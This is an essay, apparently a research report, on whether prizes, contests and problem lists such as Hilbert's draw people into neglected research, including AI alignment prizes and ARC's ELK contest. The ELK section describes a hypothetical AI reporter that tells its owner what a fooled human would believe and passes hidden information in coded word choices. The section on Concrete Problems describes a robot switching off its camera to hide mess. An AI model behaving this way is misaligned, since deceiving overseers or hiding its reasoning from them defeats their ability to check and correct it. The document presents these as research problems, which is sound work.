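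Khan and Brunt's team do disagree about the quality of the machines the agricultural society's prizes encouraged. Khan quotes with approval Samuel Sidney, who spent ten years studying prizes and wrote in 1862 that they encouraged machines "no better than toys". Brunt and colleagues found that 63% of the inventions on a standard list of important agricultural machines had been entered at the society's shows. Sidney's verdict looks too harsh, though some of these machines would have existed without the prizes. For example, Cyrus McCormick, the American whose reapers won two of the society's gold medals, took out his first patent in 1834, before the society existed.

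For neglected problems, the ban on patents may even have been a good idea. According to Works in Progress, the Royal Society of Arts did not want to spend its limited money on inventions that the patent system would have produced anyway. It rewarded a lifeboat, a magnetic device that kept metal dust out of needle grinders' eyes and lungs, and a machine that could replace the children who cleaned chimneys. These inventions dealt with important problems that offered little profit, a kind that is often neglected, though they look minor judged by later patents. Khan herself allows that prizes might work for tropical medicines and vaccines, where the benefit to society can greatly exceed what a company could earn.

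The two histories together suggest that a prize needs people who are already close to the problem. Victorian England had plenty of workshops that could build a plough, but in the 1760s nobody in the American colonies came forward to grow hemp for a few hundred pounds. The later cholera prizes drew plenty of entrants but hardly any with something useful to offer. The scientists who answered targeted grant calls were also mostly those whose work was already very close to the topic. A prize can reach people whom a grant committee has never heard of, but it probably cannot draw them much further from their existing work than a grant can.

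### Driverless cars

Modern contests can attract many entrants. Netflix offered $1 million in 2006 for better predictions of which films its customers would like, and about 27,000 entrants signed up, though Khan notes that the company got only limited benefit from the winning code. Brunt and colleagues report that 26 teams competing for a $10 million private spaceflight prize together spent more than $100 million. But a review that The Living Library summarised found very few studies that had tested whether prizes led to more innovation.

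The DARPA Grand Challenge is a useful case because several entrants had well-known careers afterwards. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself about 140 miles across the Mojave Desert. The best one got about seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize for a second contest in 2005, when five vehicles finished a 132-mile course and a team from Stanford University won. A team from Carnegie Mellon University won a third contest, held in a mock city in 2007.

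Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, went on to start Google's driverless car project, which became the company Waymo. Chris Urmson, a leader of the Carnegie Mellon team, later ran the Google project and then co-founded Aurora, which develops driverless lorries. Neither was much of a bystander, since both were already robotics researchers and Carnegie Mellon had been building self-driving vans since the 1980s.

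David Hall is a better example. His company, Velodyne, made loudspeakers. He entered the desert race with his brother, decided that the vehicles needed better sensors, and developed a spinning laser scanner that measured distances in every direction. He never won the prize, but he sold the scanner to other teams, and most of the vehicles that finished the 2007 contest carried one.

He might not have built the scanner without the race, which showed him the need for it. It is much harder to say that driverless cars as a whole depended on the contest, because computers and sensors were improving quickly and somebody would presumably have combined them. These are also the careers that people remember. Hundreds of students and hobbyists worked on vehicles that broke down in the desert, and a fair estimate of the contest's effect would have to include what became of them. In addition to offering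 the prize, DARPA paid some teams up to $1 million each towards their costs before the 2007 contest, much as the Board of Longitude had paid Harrison.

### What happens after a recognition prize?

*Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) is by far the largest study of recognition prizes. It linked 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 scientific topics. A topic counted as prizewinning if the winner had published at least ten papers on it, including some before the prize.

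They then looked for five comparison topics for each one. These had to come from the same discipline, and to have grown in the same way in each of the ten years before the prize. Jin and colleagues checked this on six measures: papers, citations, the citations of the topic's leading scientists, and the numbers of continuing scientists, new entrants and stars. A star was someone among the most cited 5% in the whole discipline. After the prize, they measured the gap in year t as

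Δ(t) = log Y(t) − log Ỹ(t)

where Y is the figure for the prizewinning topic and Ỹ is the average for its five matches. A gap of 0.3129 in new entrants, for example, means 36.7% more of them, because e^0.3129 is 1.367.

The prizewinning topics pulled ahead of matched topics without a prize in the year after the award, and the gap was still widening ten years later. By then they had 40% more papers, 33% more citations, 37% more new entrants and 47% more star scientists. Nearly half of the new entrants were rookies, who had no earlier subject to give up. If the prizes caused this growth, they brought in the people who are probably easiest to recruit.

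Jin and colleagues also report that prizewinning topics retained 55% more scientists. This figure compares the number of continuing scientists in a topic each year, not the share who stay. A topic that takes in more newcomers will later have more continuing scientists even if each one is just as likely to leave as before, so some of the 55% probably counts the extra newcomers a second time.

### Did the juries see it coming?

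Juries might be good at spotting topics that are about to grow quickly. Matching deals with part of this, because the comparison topics had been growing just as fast before the prize. But jurors know things that publication counts don't capture. They may have heard that a new instrument works, or that the best students are asking about a subject. Matching also forces the two groups to look alike until the prize year, so any difference can appear only afterwards. The sudden start of growth is therefore weaker evidence for the prize's effect than it seems, because topics chosen by a jury with good foresight would show the same pattern.

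In one of several checks, Jin and colleagues found no unusual growth in the comparison topics after the prize year, which makes it less likely that some event caused growth across the whole discipline. This does little to rule out the possibility that prize committees chose topics they expected to grow.

Their funding check is more useful. For 2,853 topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), they found that prizewinning topics had received about the same funding as their matches before the prize, or slightly less, and that this funding stayed flat afterwards. Grant reviewers also try to pick promising topics, so we would expect them to have given these topics more money if experts could already see a boom coming. This is modest evidence that the prizes did not simply go to topics already expected to grow, though it comes from one funder in one area of science. It also means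 extra NIH grants did not drive the growth.

Topics grew more when the prize was specific to one discipline, came with money or honoured recent work. Recency had one of the strongest links to growth, while money added only 1.9% to the growth in citations. The link with recency fits both explanations. Newcomers may find a young topic more inviting once it has a prize, but a jury that honours recent work is also more likely to pick a topic with most of its growth still to come.

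Only 60% of the prizewinning topics outgrew the topics they were matched with, so a prize does not guarantee that people will follow. Jin and colleagues describe their findings as a statistical link and say that a firm conclusion may require natural experiments.

A good test would compare winning topics with those that juries shortlisted and passed over. The jurors would have seen promise in both, so a gap between them would be much harder to attribute to the jurors' foresight. Economists have already compared people in this way, setting winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics against other strong contenders. Jin and colleagues cite findings that prizewinners tend to move on to new topics, and that contenders' papers then collect fewer citations than expected. The second finding suggests that a prize may draw some of its attention away from neighbouring work, which would be a problem for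 field-building.

Even if prizes cause growth, the result may not carry over to neglected problems. Every topic in the study had a scientist with at least ten papers on it and enough standing to win a recognised prize. A problem that almost nobody works on may have no such person, in which case a jury would have to wait for someone to do the work before it could award a prize.

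## Did prize contests recruit people into AI alignment?

In November 2017, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev offered $5,000 for new ideas about AI alignment. Both wrote on LessWrong, a forum where much early alignment research appeared. No organisation backed them, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded the prize. In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) called alignment difficult, important and "under-studied". Anyone could enter by publishing something online within two months, even a short post.

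More than 40 entries arrived. The organisers tripled the payout and held three more rounds:

| Round | Dates | Entries | Prizes | Promised | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November–December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 | January–March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 | April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

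The forum's summary page, LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, puts the total at $50,000, but the four rounds add up to $60,000.

Some of the fall in entries may come from how the organisers counted. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) reported 12 participants, rather than entries, in the third round and limited everyone to one entry in the fourth. But they saw a real drop themselves, so they gave the last round five and a half months instead of two and a half.

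### Who won, and what the prize changed

The 17 prizes went to 14 people. Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy each won three times, and both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had studied alignment for years. Alexander Turner, a doctoral student, won twice. These three won $38,000 of the $60,000, including one prize won with a co-author.

The first round was the most open to outsiders, but even there four of the six winners worked for MIRI or another institute concerned with the long-term future (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement*). The other two were unaffiliated. One of them, Alex Mennen, said in the comments that he had thought of one of his winning ideas before the prize existed, at a summer programme for people interested in AI.

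In the second round, first prize went to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a 67-page paper that was already under way when the round began (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018). One reader couldn't see the point of this if the goal was to stimulate work that would not otherwise have happened. The reply evidently came from Christiano, since its writer would otherwise have kept the prize money. He wanted good alignment work to pay reliably, and he thought that rewarding only work the prize had caused would push every winner to present their work that way.

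This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the contest more like a recognition prize, which can only recruit people if onlookers expect it to continue. Another reader later argued that newcomers would need to see a steady stream of awards for a year or more before they put in the effort to catch up. The organisers stopped after 14 months, which left that claim untested.

The prize did change what some established researchers wrote. Garrabrant's winning post, a classification of the ways a measure stops working once people aim for it, had sat about 20% finished in his drafts for months. He said that he probably would not have completed it without the prize, and that it started him writing publicly. Kosoy thought she probably would otherwise have written her third-round entry, an essay setting out her research agenda, much later or not at all, because she was usually reluctant to publish without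 substantial theorems. Both were replying to the people who had just paid them, so they may have overstated the prize's effect. But their accounts are specific enough to be believable, and getting a researcher's private ideas into a form others can use has some value.

There is much less evidence that the contests brought in new people. One reader of the first results reported making a real effort on alignment because of the prize, though not for the money. The reader had ignored the original announcement but was persuaded by the list of winners, apparently because it included someone they had once argued with on the forum and considered an equal.

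### Why people stopped entering

In the fourth round's *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev said they were stopping the prize because participation had slowed from round to round. Slepnev added in the comments that he had suggested stopping, that he had no good ideas for making the prize grow, and that working on a project without growth was no fun.

A shortage of money doesn't explain the decline in entries very well. The first round drew 40 entries for a promised $5,000, an average of $125 each. The last drew ten for at least $10,000, or at least $1,000 each. One reader pointed out that the odds improve as entrants drop out, so the number of entries ought to settle somewhere above zero. It might have settled at ten, but a fifth round would have been needed to confirm that.

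Slepnev thought the novelty had worn off and prestige was a stronger incentive than money. Prestige shrinks when fewer people enter, which discourages others from entering. He expected ten times the money to attract mostly bad entries. Raising the average value of the English farm-machinery prizes did not bring more entrants, which gives his view some support. Another reader replied that nobody had yet tried paying enough for a productive person to live on alignment prizes alone.

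Discouragement may have mattered more. One entrant guessed that about 30 people had tried early on and given up because the winning work looked more polished than anything they thought they could produce. The entrant had felt the same way in the second round and would probably have stopped if the prize had been the only reason to continue. The list of winners could therefore encourage readers who recognised a peer in it and discourage those who saw only professionals.

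Others thought the winners were mostly people who would have done the work anyway. A reader who worked on the LessWrong site went through the awards and could not find a winner with a full-time project outside alignment. This reader had not entered because they expected a piece with any chance of winning to take about a month.

Turner replied that he was an exception. During the third round he was researching the computational design of molecules and finishing coursework. He developed his winning idea in his spare time, perhaps five to ten hours a week. The idea was to stop an AI system from causing unwanted side effects by giving it a list of permitted changes. He had no research funding during the school year and worked as a teaching assistant.

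The prize could therefore reach someone without an alignment job, but it does not seem to have recruited Turner. He said the core idea came to him within an hour of starting to think about *Concrete Problems*, a 2016 paper on AI safety, and that he developed it for his application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The chance of an internship there seems to have come before the prize. By the time he won again, he was a former CHAI intern (CHAI, 2019).

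The discussion persuaded Slepnev that a competition was the wrong way to bring in beginners, who he thought needed gradual rewards instead of a single high-stakes one. He suggested subsidizing study and mentoring. Mowshowitz promised to write up his own lessons within a month. Readers reminded him several times, and one who later looked for the post could not find it.

### Eliciting Latent Knowledge

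Christiano tried a very different contest in early 2022. He had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where he and Mark Xu, then its only other researcher, were working on a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

They explained it with a diamond in a vault. An AI system runs the vault's defences and can predict what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. A thief might steal the diamond and fool the camera with a picture of it. The system would correctly predict that the camera will show a diamond, and to do so it must in some sense have worked out that someone would tamper with the camera. The owner sees only the camera's image and would like to ask the system whether the diamond is still there.

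The obvious approach is to train a second component, the "reporter", to answer questions using the system's internal workings, and to reward it for correct answers in simple cases where people can check what happened. But two kinds of reporter would pass every check. An honest one reports the information the system has, while the other predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the person has been fooled, which is when the owner most needs the truth.

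Entrants had to propose a training method that would produce the honest reporter. ARC would then look for a counterexample, a possible situation in which the method would produce the other reporter. The situation did not have to be likely. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal earned $5,000 if it survived all the published counterexamples and ARC had to think of a new one. An especially promising or surprising idea could earn up to $50,000.

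One popular proposal, for example, was to reward the reporter whenever its answers helped a second AI with some task, because honest answers should carry useful information. ARC's counterexample was that the reporter could give false answers and pass the useful information in code, through its choice of words. Proposals that failed in this way received an honourable mention. Some entrants won prizes for blocking the code, for example by allowing only a small set of possible answers, which forced ARC to imagine a reporter that hid its code in invented details no observation could contradict, such as events on the dark side of the moon.

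ARC's main goal was to find people to hire. It worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. In the rules, ARC also said that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and it invited them to ask "dumb" questions.

ARC received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and gave 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Several proposals contained tricks or counterexamples new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. There were fewer entrants than proposals, since the first 30 proposals came from 25 people and at least one entrant sent in five.

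That entrant also got more feedback from a specialist than beginners in any field usually do. After the results, he argued publicly that ARC had misjudged his fifth proposal. An ARC researcher asked him for an exact description and offered objections, then realised he had been looking at the entrant's second proposal. The researcher went back to the fifth, agreed that it was harder to break, and sketched a new counterexample.

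### What became of the ELK winners?

ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* counts eight people who won $70,000 for proposals sent in by mid-January, but it lists Jacob Hilton twice, so there were seven. Three of them are fairly easy to trace.

Sam Marks won the most, $20,000. He was a doctoral student at Harvard working on p-adic Hodge theory, a branch of pure mathematics far from AI, according to his academic page, *Samuel Marks*. That summer he joined the first full-scale cohort of the MATS mentoring programme, whose mentors included people from ARC. He then did postdoctoral research in interpretability and now leads a team at Anthropic that works on honesty and oversight, according to MATS's profile *Sam Marks*. Of the three, he comes closest to a bystander who became a contributor. But the contest and the fellowship came within months of each other, and he must already have had some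 interest in alignment to spend time on such a difficult puzzle.

Hilton was not a bystander. After a doctorate in set theory, he had worked at OpenAI on interpretability and on training models with human feedback, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. Of the five full-time researchers on ARC's staff page, he is the only named first-round winner. He was a useful hire for an organisation that began with two people, but ARC could probably have found him without a contest.

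Scott Viteri studied computer science at MIT and then went to Stanford. He writes in his CV that his goal is to reduce existential risk from AI, and that he is thinking about how to bridge the worldviews of two different intelligences, which is very close to the ELK problem. Open Philanthropy granted $153,820 for alignment research by him and his professor, Clark Barrett (*Stanford University AI Alignment Research Barrett and Viteri*). He is clearly a contributor, but his background was already in AI, so he started closer to alignment than Marks did.

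Three careers are too few to establish a rate, and they probably make the contest look more effective than it was, because a winner who went back to another subject has little reason to mention alignment on a professional page. Holden Karnofsky, who would have won the next largest sum, did not need recruiting. He helped run Open Philanthropy and sent in proposals that ARC judged to be worth $15,000, but he sat on ARC's board and could not accept the money. He was a grantmaker, not an AI researcher, so the contest was open to able people from outside the field. However, he had read a draft of the problem and questioned its authors about it.

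The contest also affected people who won nothing. One first-round entrant wrote in the comments on ARC's results that they had gone down a lot of blind alleys but learned a few basics of modern machine learning. Another participant, who had just moved to Berkeley, asked a friend to come and work on ELK together. The friend came, met people in the field, moved to Berkeley and later became a research resident at Anthropic. The contest's figures don't include her, or any people who spent weeks on the problem and concluded that alignment was not for them.

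### The interpretability challenges

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set two puzzles in mechanistic interpretability. He trained two small neural networks to sort inputs into two groups according to a secret rule, and asked people to recover the rule by examining the networks. He thought interpretability researchers had been choosing models and tasks that suited their methods, and he wanted a test they could not pick.

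Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes how Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges within months. The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two groups. Images that differed a little or a lot from one particular image went into one group, and those in between went into the other. The solvers found that the network had developed detectors for that image and for its opposite.

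The second network classified pairs of numbers by a complicated formula. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network worked but did not recover the formula. They argued that recovering it was impractical because the network had learned to classify each pair by its neighbours without representing the formula. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk" and said that it weakened some of the case for optimism about interpretability, so the contest produced a useful result.

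The contest probably did not produce new researchers. Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, in the same year. Heimersheim had trained in astronomy but was already publishing interpretability work when Casper posted the puzzles. At Hobbhahn and Heimersheim's request, Casper and Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, gave the $1,500 in prize money to AI Safety Support, a charity, which also suggests that the two were committed to the field before they began. Several other people tried one or both puzzles and told Casper they were stuck. Some of them may have been newcomers, but the contest had no smaller prize for partial progress.

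### Task, feedback, money and follow-up

Casper's task was the most exact of the three, but it was still not easy to enter. The AI Alignment Prize accepted almost any new idea, so a philosopher or a mathematician could start from what they knew, but beginners had to guess what the judges wanted. One reader of the first results had not realised that blog posts counted. ELK was a hard problem with a long, dense write-up, but ARC's examples showed what a valid attempt looked like, and entrants knew in advance what would earn $5,000.

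Slepnev and his colleagues also gave feedback, mostly by email to people who entered early. One first-round winner said that thoughtful comments could be almost more rewarding than money. ARC answered questions in public, where people who had not entered could read the answers too.

ARC also rewarded a larger share of submissions, paying something for 28% of proposals, compared with 15% of entries in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize. Its $1,000 honourable mentions were close to the gradual rewards that Slepnev had decided beginners need. Larger sums don't necessarily reach newcomers. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran the AI Worldviews Contest, for essays that bore on its own views about AI, with first prizes of $50,000. It also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute, which it had already supported with $6.3 million in grants.

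ELK's design may not explain its 197 proposals, because the contest came four years after the AI Alignment Prize, when more people had heard of alignment, and offered much more money. ELK also ran only once. The AI Alignment Prize looked like a success after its first round too, and its entries did not collapse until the third.

The contests differed most in what they led to. The AI Alignment Prize led only to a payment and the chance to enter again, whereas ARC was looking for staff. ALTER, a non-profit research organisation, later explicitly linked a prize to employment. It offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to Kosoy's research agenda by October 2023, and said that winners might be offered a research position to continue the work. A possible job addresses the last of the six steps from bystander to contributor, which a cash prize does not.

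ARC may have accidentally made a better test possible. It admitted that it made many fuzzy judgements and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, so some people received $1,000 and others $5,000 for proposals of much the same quality. Comparing what the two groups did next would be a little like comparing the winners and losers of a lottery, and would give a rough idea of whether winning a full prize kept people in the field. It would not show how many would have come to alignment without a contest, because both groups had entered one.

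## What did Hilbert's problems and later research agendas change?

ARC could pay for good proposals and offer jobs afterwards. Most people who want to draw researchers to a problem have much less to offer, so they publish a document arguing that certain questions matter and hope others will take them up. The most famous example is a lecture by the German mathematician David Hilbert.

Hilbert was already a leading figure when he accepted an invitation to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris in August 1900. According to the historian Jeremy Gray, Hilbert's friend Hermann Minkowski urged him to describe the problems mathematicians should work on next, because people might then still be talking about the speech decades later. *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900* (Grattan-Guinness, 2000) recounts that Hilbert wrote the lecture too late for the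 congress programme, gave it in the section on bibliography and history, and had time for only ten problems. He published all 23 soon afterwards. Charlotte Angas Scott, who reported on the congress for an American journal, called the discussion that followed "rather desultory", though another journal recorded a good reception.

In the published text, *Mathematical Problems* (1900, reprinted in 2000), Hilbert also explained what makes a good problem. It should be clear enough to explain to a stranger in the street, and hard enough to entice people but not completely inaccessible, "lest it mock at our efforts". A solution should follow in a finite number of steps from exactly stated assumptions, and a proof of impossibility counts as a solution. Hilbert warned that it is often impossible to judge a problem's value in advance. He thought people usually get stuck because they have not yet solved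 some simpler problem, which they should look for first.

### Four of the 23

Hilbert's own problems did not all meet this standard, and their fates varied a great deal.

| Problem | What Hilbert wanted | In the Paris talk? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | Two solids of equal volume that nobody can cut into matching pieces | No | Max Dehn found them within months |
| 8th | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and answers to other questions about prime numbers | Yes | Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with AI in 2026 |
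| 10th | A procedure for telling whether an equation has whole-number solutions | No | Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that none exists |
| 23rd | Further development of the calculus of variations | No | Nothing that could count as a solution |

The third problem is about tetrahedra, which are pyramids with a triangular base. One can always cut a polygon into pieces and reassemble them into any other polygon of the same area. Hilbert suspected that this fails for solids, and said that one could prove it by finding two tetrahedra of equal base and height that cannot be cut into matching pieces. Dehn, his former doctoral student, solved the problem before the lecture's official publication, as Graves (2001) notes in a review of Gray's book *The Hilbert Challenge*.

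In modern form, Dehn's proof gives every solid a total:

D = Σ ℓ × f(θ)

The sum adds ℓ × f(θ) over the solid's edges, where ℓ is the length of an edge, θ is the angle between the two faces that meet there, and f is a function for which f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) and f(180°) = 0. Cutting up a solid leaves the total unchanged. If a cut splits the angle at an edge, the values for the two parts add up to the old value. A cut also creates new edges, but the angles around each of these add up to 180° or 360°, so they contribute nothing. A cube has only right angles, so its total is zero. The angle of a regular tetrahedron is about 70.5°, and its exact value is not a rational multiple of 180°, so one can choose f to give the tetrahedron a nonzero total. The tetrahedron therefore cannot be cut up and reassembled into a cube. Two well-chosen tetrahedra of equal base and height also have different totals.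 The proof took a clever idea but no new branch of mathematics.

The tenth problem, just as easy to state, asked for a procedure that would determine whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. The equation 3x + 6y = 5, for example, has none, because the left side is always a multiple of three. Proving that no such procedure exists requires an exact definition of a procedure, which mathematicians lacked until Alan Turing and others supplied one in the 1930s. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson later showed that equations can imitate computer programs if one can write an equation in which one unknown grows roughly exponentially with another. Matiyasevich, aged 22, found such an equation using the Fibonacci numbers. Turing had shown that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop, so no procedure can tell for every equation whether it has a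 solution.

Logicians, one of them also a philosopher, answered a question about whole numbers. Robinson and Matiyasevich later worked together despite the Cold War.

The Riemann hypothesis was already four decades old in 1900. It is equivalent to a limit on how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread:

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x log x

Here π(x) is the number of primes up to x, Li(x) is a smooth estimate of that number, and C is a constant. According to Graves, Hilbert expected mathematicians to prove the Riemann hypothesis before they solved his seventh problem, which is about powers of certain numbers and was solved in 1934. Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released his proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is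 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct.

Hilbert's twenty-third and last problem was a general call for more work on the calculus of variations, which he thought mathematicians undervalued. The calculus of variations is used to find the curve or shape that makes some quantity as small or as large as possible, such as the slope down which a bead slides fastest. The twenty-third problem is the item on his list most like an appeal on behalf of a neglected problem, but it posed no specific question that anyone could claim to have answered. Grattan-Guinness asks why Hilbert did not urge the same for every branch of mathematics, and points out that he had only recently become interested in this one.

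Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* gives a more favorable account of the vague problems. It credits Hilbert's challenge with part of the growth of mathematics since 1900 and argues that some of the messier problems helped mathematicians work out what the right questions were. This could well be true, but it is hard to check without a specific result that can be traced to the list.

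Hilbert's nineteenth problem allows a fairer comparison because it is a precise question about the same subject. He asked whether the solutions to certain problems in the calculus of variations are always analytic, an especially strong kind of smoothness. In 1904 Serge Bernstein travelled from Paris to Göttingen, where Hilbert worked, to present his proof that they are. Gray traces much of the later theory of partial differential equations to work that this problem inspired. Hilbert made the general appeal in the same lecture, but it is hard to connect a comparable person or result with it.

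Precision seems to help because readers can tell where to start and when they have finished. It does not explain how long a problem lasts, since the three precise problems in the table lasted a few months, 70 years and 126 years. Those differences come from the problems' difficulty, which even Hilbert misjudged.

Prestige doesn't explain the differences well, because every problem on the list had some. The mathematician Hermann Weyl said that solving one put a person in the "honours class" of mathematicians. The prestige did attract people. Gray describes Ludwig Bieberbach, who solved part of the eighteenth problem in 1908, as an opportunist who wanted the fame.

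Solving a problem quickly doesn't necessarily bring many people to it. Dehn needed no collaborators, while the tenth problem occupied several people for decades. Someone who wants more contributors may be better off with a question that takes a while to solve. After mathematicians solved the fifth problem in 1952, Jean-Pierre Serre, who had wanted to solve it himself, said that the solution "all but killed the problem" because he could see little left to find.

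### Did the list direct twentieth-century mathematics?

Gray thinks the problems very quickly got young mathematicians to create the future Hilbert had imagined, though Hilbert's picture of it was not always accurate. Besides Bernstein and Bieberbach, these mathematicians included Helmut Hasse, who solved the eleventh problem in 1923 and the ninth in 1927, and Emil Artin, who solved much of the seventeenth in 1926.

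Other mathematicians think this influence is easy to exaggerate. In *The Sayings of the Fathers*, Davis (2000) reviewed a volume that the International Mathematical Union had commissioned with Hilbert's list in mind. In that volume, Michael Atiyah wrote that "Hilbert's own work" had much more influence than his problems, and Vladimir Arnold thought that Henri Poincaré and Weyl had influenced mathematics more deeply. These are eminent mathematicians' impressions, and nobody had measured the influences they compared.

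Hilbert's omissions are better evidence of what his list changed. Grattan-Guinness notes that the list had no problems in matrix theory or mathematical statistics, and very little on applied mathematics. Hilbert mentioned Fermat's Last Theorem and the three-body problem (how three bodies move under one another's gravity) in his introduction but left them off the list. Matrix theory and statistics became large subjects anyway, and Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. A subject did not need Hilbert's endorsement to grow, although his endorsement may have helped some grow faster.

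Hilbert did not press the problems on his own students, and Gray says that most of them worked on other things. Some of his influence came through teaching. Teiji Takagi studied under him in Göttingen in 1900 and published an important generalisation of one of the problems in 1920. Artin came across Takagi's work almost by accident, and his use of it allowed Hasse to solve the ninth problem. Hilbert's list, his teaching and chance all contributed to that result, and no one can say how much was due to each.

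Hilbert's list probably had the least effect on its most famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which would have attracted mathematicians without him, and the most on some of the obscure ones. His former student Otto Blumenthal later judged that very few of the problems came from the general state of mathematics or from other people's research. Grattan-Guinness uses this remark to argue that the list was a personal selection and that its glamour may have distorted later priorities. Blumenthal's remark is also a reason to doubt that Hilbert only predicted what mathematicians were going to do. If few other people cared about a problem in 1900, its later popularity is more likely to be Hilbert's doing.

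A historian could test this by comparing Hilbert's problems with similar ones he left out, much as Jin and colleagues matched prizewinning topics with topics that had not won. Even a large effect would not mean that other people could repeat it, because Hilbert's readers were mostly mathematicians already. They had less to learn than complete outsiders would, and they had good reason to care what he thought.

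### Seven problems worth a million dollars each

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation set up by the financier Landon Clay, chose problems that were already famous. On 24 May 2000 it announced a $7 million fund for seven problems, with no time limit, according to its book *The Millennium Prize Problems*. The board members who selected them, including Wiles, wanted to record some of the hardest existing problems rather than define new challenges as Hilbert had. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists.

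If obscure problems gain the most from a list, the Millennium Prize list probably did little to change what mathematicians worked on. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) gives three purposes, none of which was quite to recruit mathematicians: to show the public that mathematics still has important unsolved problems, to stress the value of working on the deepest ones, and to recognise historic achievements.

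The Millennium Prize money does not seem to have motivated the people who succeeded. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about which shapes count as three-dimensional spheres, in papers he posted in 2002 and 2003. He built on a method that Richard Hamilton had introduced in 1982, long before the prize existed. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) recounts that Perelman refused the $1 million because he objected to the Clay Mathematics Institute not honouring Hamilton too.

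In September 2026 OpenAI solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million in computing and electricity. OpenAI said it would not seek the $1 million prize. The mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute as experts on the subject, so a listed problem can now be solved without attracting many human contributors. The Clay institute expects understanding the Riemann proof to be "arduous", and that work may give newcomers something to do. As of 4 December 2026, the institute had not awarded a prize for either proof.

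Attaching money to a problem also makes its exact wording more important. The official version of the Navier–Stokes problem lets the solver apply an outside force to the fluid, and OpenAI's method depends on one. Many experts had imagined the problem without the force, so Scientific American expected some of them to call this a loophole. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result. Prizes also tend to favour questions with a definite end, because a sponsor could hardly offer $1 million for "further development of the calculus of variations". Many neglected problems are still too poorly understood to be turned into such questions.

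### Agendas for AI alignment

Alignment researchers faced that difficulty in the 2010s, when few people agreed on the field's questions. In 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published a technical agenda for MIRI, the non-profit whose staff later won several of the AI Alignment Prizes. They assumed that AI systems might greatly exceed human abilities, and asked readers to develop the mathematical theory needed to make such systems reliable.

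One of their topics was logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed an answer called logical induction. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a betting market, and the prices are good enough if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

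This was a substantial result, but it came from people working with MIRI, not from readers who had found the agenda on their own. The agenda's influence on funders is easier to trace. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about the research. In 2017 it promised $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had reviewed the work on logical induction very favourably. The agenda alone had not been enough to win this larger grant. MIRI has since turned mainly to policy and public communication.

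*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) addressed a much larger group. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three colleagues, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described five problems that machine learning researchers could study with their usual tools, and illustrated them with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or switch off its camera so that it could no longer see any mess. The other three problems were how to supervise the robot when people can check its work only occasionally, how to let it explore without causing a disaster, and how it should behave in surroundings unlike those it had trained in.

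"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested experiments. For the vase problem, a researcher could build a simple simulated room, give an agent the task of moving a block, and see whether it learned to avoid breaking things the task never mentioned. A graduate student could start on this within days, whereas MIRI's agenda first required learning a good deal of logic.

Some people took up the paper's suggestions. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a set of small grid worlds for testing agents on side effects, cheating on rewards, safe exploration and unfamiliar surroundings. Alexander Turner's prizewinning idea about side effects also began with the paper. His is one of the few documented cases of an agenda reaching someone outside the field.

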